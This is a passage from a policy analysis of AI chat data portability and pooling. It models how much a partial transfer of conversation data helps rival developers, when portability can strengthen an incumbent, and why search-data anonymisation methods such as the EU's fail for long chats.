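Researchers have already begun to build pools without a rule. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat now holds 4.8 million conversations, and presents its own collection of 24,000 chats with assistants that search the web. Lam and Liu mention open-data initiatives as a possible source of training data for entrants. A government could go further by funding a trustee to collect donated chats, clean them and license them to developers.

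A shared data pool helps rivals learn from many users' conversations, and it narrows the leader's advantage even if the leader can use it too. Suppose a rival has 1 million usable conversations, the leader has 100 million, and both add a public pool of 5 million. The leader's data advantage falls from 100:1 to 17.5:1 (105 million divided by 6 million). If quality rises with the logarithm of data, the quality gap between them shrinks by 38%.

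The trustee would have difficulty getting enough recent chats from enough kinds of people. If each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reports had only one conversation a week, all of WildChat would equal 0.4% of one week's conversations. Donors may also be more technical or less concerned about privacy than other users, and a company could donate invented chats that praise its own products. The trustee would have to pay for checks to catch invented chats, and perhaps offer donors something in return for real ones.

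### How much a partial transfer is worth

Portability usually moves only a small share of the leader's data, but the first additional records are worth more than later ones. Suppose a leader holds *R* times as much data as its rival and users send the rival a share *s* of it. With logarithmic returns, the rival gets this fraction of the improvement it would get from all the leader's data:

fraction = ln(1 + sR) / ln(1 + R)

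The American court's comparison of Google and Bing implies an *R* of 15.7. Bing would get about 21% of the full benefit if users moved 5% of Google's data, and about 5% if they moved 1%. Allcott and colleagues estimated a 1.3-point gain in click-through rate for Bing, so those shares equal 0.27 and 0.07 points.

These results depend on the size of the data gap. The 1.3-point estimate is for a Bing with 4.28 times its present data, or an *R* of only 3.3. At that ratio, a 5% transfer gives 10% of the benefit, or 0.14 points. If the court's ratio is right and each doubling is still worth 0.6 points, the full benefit is about 2.4 points and a 5% transfer gives 0.5 points, which is still a small effect on search.

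| Leader's data relative to the rival's (R) | 1% moved | 5% moved | 20% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| 15.7 | 5% | 21% | 50% |
| 100 | 15% | 39% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 57% | 77% |

Small rivals get a larger fraction of the benefit because they start with so little data. A company with a thousandth of the leader's data would have 51 times as much as before if it received 5% of the leader's. But it would receive the full 5% only if users all chose it. If they divided the 5% equally among five rivals, each would get 1% of the leader's data and, at an *R* of 15.7, 5% of the benefit instead of 21%.

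The shape of the curve relating data to quality matters as much as the amount of data. If every record were worth the same, moving 5% of the data would give the rival 5% of the benefit. If quality stopped improving once the rival had three times its present data, then at an *R* of 15.7 the same transfer would give 53% of the benefit, and moving about 13% of the data would give all of it.

A small transfer of chats could be more valuable than a similar transfer of searches, because a correction to an assistant may improve its answers on many subjects, while a click mostly helps a search engine answer the same query or a similar one. But a chat archive contains reactions to another company's model and usually leaves out signals such as whether the user copied an answer, so each record may be less useful to a rival. If each transferred record were worth half as much as one of the rival's own,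 a 5% transfer at an *R* of 15.7 would give 12% of the benefit.

The share *s* is also a share of data rather than of users. Heavy users might be 1% of users and hold 5% of the conversations, but many who move their chats will not let the new developer train on them. The formula covers only what a developer learns from pooled data. Someone who moves a complete history can get most of the personal benefit even if nobody else moves theirs.

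### When portability could strengthen the leader

Lam and Liu's argument that portability can protect an incumbent depends on how much data people hand over before a rival arrives. In their model, each unit of data is worth 1 to the user in a basic service and a further *v* in services that only the incumbent can build by analysing data, such as recommendations. Portability lets users take the basic value to an entrant but not *v*.

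In the version where those extra services depend on everybody's pooled data, and with the cost of providing data set at 1, each user provides

data = 1 + F + λ(1 − F)

where *F* is the chance of staying with the incumbent and λ is the degree of portability, from 0 to 1. To win, the entrant's basic product must be better by more than

required lead = (1 − λ + v) × data

Suppose *F* is 0.2 when nothing is portable. Users then provide 1.2 units, but they would provide 2 under full portability because their data would keep its basic value after they switch. If *v* is 4, the required lead rises from 6 (5 × 1.2) to 8 (4 × 2), so entry becomes harder. If *v* is 0.5, the required lead falls from 1.8 to 1. Every step towards full portability raises the barrier only if *v* is above 2.

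For assistant memory, *v* may be fairly low, since a rival's model can draw many of the same conclusions from the raw chats. It could be higher for learning across users, or for a company that uses chats to improve several other products. Lam and Liu find that portability is more likely to restrict entry when the incumbent offers many connected services. Google fits that case better than a company with only an assistant, because it offers email, maps and search as well as Gemini.

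The argument also depends on people planning ahead. Lam and Liu cite evidence from an American energy programme that people were more willing to provide data when it was more portable. But they show that if users think only about the present, portability doesn't change how much data they provide and always makes entry easier. Most people probably paste a document into an assistant because they need help with it that day. They may think further ahead when they spend an evening writing instructions for its memory. The risk is greatest if people expect to switch easily but overlook the services they would lose, because they then provide more data and find it harder to leave than they expected.

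In Lam and Liu's basic model, users are better off because their data are worth more to them, even when new companies find it harder to enter the market. Users could lose later if a better company stays out. Lam and Liu suggest making more kinds of data portable, which for AI would mean including memories the assistant wrote itself.

Another objection is that leaders can import data from challengers. Lam and Liu note that their result may be stronger when data move from the entrant to the incumbent. But for pooled data alone, copying in both directions tends to help the smaller company. Suppose the leader has 100 units of data and its rival has 10. If each receives 5% of the other's data, the leader's data grow by 0.5% and the rival's by 50%. With logarithmic returns to data, the gap would widen only if the rival's users moved their data at more than about 100 times the rate of the leader's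 users.

Losing users is the greater danger for challengers, because the users' future conversations go with them. The EU's Data Act is one precedent for an asymmetric rule, since it does not let gatekeepers use its sharing right to receive data from connected devices. A similar ban for chats would protect challengers but stop people from moving their own history to a gatekeeper's assistant if they preferred it. A milder rule could let a leading company use imported chats to serve the person who brought them, but not to train models for everyone.

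Lower switching costs can also make a leader compete harder for users it would otherwise have left to a newcomer. In Giovannetti and Siciliani's model, this competition can discourage newcomers from entering the market, especially when a policy helps the people most reluctant to move. A regulator that counted only new companies would miss any benefit users get from the leader's response.

### Whether sharing weakens the incentive to collect data

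Reimsbach-Kounatze and Molnar warn that portability can discourage investment in data, and report the complaint that European banks must give other companies access to account data without getting comparable data back. An AI developer could make the same complaint if it had to share chats with a technology company that did not share its own search and shopping records. Brazil addressed this by requiring recipients to share data too. If every recipient of AI chats had to do so, data would flow back to the leading AI developer, so a regulator might require it only of large recipients.

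Ordinary interaction data are a by-product of running the assistant, and a developer would still need them to improve its own model. The objection is stronger for data that a company pays for, such as expert grading, or creates through a costly feature. A rule could exclude paid judgements, as the American search order excluded the scores of Google's human raters.

Lam and Liu also identify an effect on how an incumbent invests to keep rivals out. It can invest in its basic product or in the extra services it builds from data, and the return on the services relative to the product rises in proportion to the amount of data users provide. In the example above, that amount grows from 1.2 to 2 units, so the relative return rises by two-thirds. Portability could therefore lead a developer to spend more on personalised features that users cannot take with them and less on the underlying assistant.

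Google also objected that recipients of its search data could copy the output of its algorithms and benefit from its investment without paying for it. The Commission replied that the law names the data to share and sets no limit beyond anonymisation. The objection is more serious for chats. A search log mostly contains links to other people's pages, while a chat log contains the assistant's answers, which a rival could use to train its own model through distillation. A regulator could exclude the answers from the shared data, but a user's complaint such as "too formal" means little without the text it refers to.

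### Why chats are hard to anonymise

Exports and continuous access do not require anonymised data, because the user chooses who receives it. They still require secure transfers and limits on what recipients may do with information about other people. Bulk sharing depends on anonymisation, and an anonymisation method designed for search data would remove much of what makes chats useful.

The EU method deletes searches that contain rare terms or exceed a length limit. For English, the limit is between 50 and 75 characters, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people using a chatbot to look for datasets wrote prompts averaging about 22 words in one task and 34 in another, or roughly 130 and 200 characters, both over the limit. Everyday chats can be much longer. In the *Search Arena* figures, the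 average WildChat prompt is about ten times as long as one addressed to an assistant that searches the web.

A regulator could set a new limit based on chats so that 95% of messages would pass, but that limit would also let through many of the long personal accounts it was meant to stop.

The rule on rare terms would be harder to adapt, because each extra word in a message raises the chance of deletion. Suppose 3% of words are rare enough to trigger the rule and they occur at random. A four-word search would survive 89% of the time, a 34-word prompt 36% of the time, and a 300-word email pasted into a chat about once in 9,000 times. A conversation with three 34-word prompts would survive intact only about 4% of the time. Real words don't occur at random, so these figures are only illustrative, but longer messages would still be deleted more often.

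The deleted messages would often be the most informative. A programmer may paste an error that names a function in their own project, or a pharmacist may ask about a drug that few people take. An assistant is more likely to fail on these messages than on a request for a pancake recipe, so the user's correction is more useful.

Names are also more revealing in chats than in searches. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* found that most searches containing names were about public figures. An analysis of DuckDuckGo's data in slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) concluded that a targeted filter would need to remove less than 5% of distinct queries. People talking to an assistant are more likely to name a manager, a patient or a former partner, and to explain how they know them. The EU order protects the identity of the person searching,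 not everyone named in the search, but the name of a manager in a chat can also identify the person who wrote it.

Deleting rare words would not solve this, since a combination of common words can also identify someone. For example, the sentence "I work nights on a children's ward in Ghent and my sister is suing our father" has no rare words but may describe only one person. A filter for rare words could therefore keep this sentence and delete the programmer's harmless error message.

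Breaking up conversations would protect people better but make the data much less useful. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines, the privacy engineer who advised the Commission, describes typing "grand prix" and then "grand prix attack". The EU method can link these searches because the second contains the first. Someone correcting an assistant is more likely to write "no, shorter" or "I meant the other file", which the method would not link to the earlier message because it repeats nothing from it.

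The limit of three linked searches would also damage chat data by splitting up longer conversations. A 12-exchange conversation would become at least four fragments, and a rival might receive a complaint without the request that led to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analysed conversations with ChatGPT, which averaged 7.5 exchanges, and with Gemini, which averaged 11.2, though the median for both was three. Conversations with Perplexity, which people use more like a search engine, averaged only 1.6. Under the EU order, Google shares only the first query in each session of AI Mode, its conversational search. Applied to chats, that rule would leave out every correction the user made later.

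Google proposed a different method, replacing each rare search with the most similar common one, but the Commission concluded that its own method kept search data more useful. A language model could similarly rewrite a chat with invented details, though this might remove the detail the user was correcting. Differential privacy offers stronger protection by adding random noise to give a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person. According to PPC Land, Desfontaines considered its guarantees largely incompatible with useful search data. Applying it to long conversations while keeping them useful would be at least as difficult.

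A donated pool can keep whole conversations, because donors can read a chat before donating it, remove a name and leave the correction in place. Few people will check thousands of chats by hand, so the trustee would still need software to flag sensitive passages and a way to remove a conversation when someone named in it objects.
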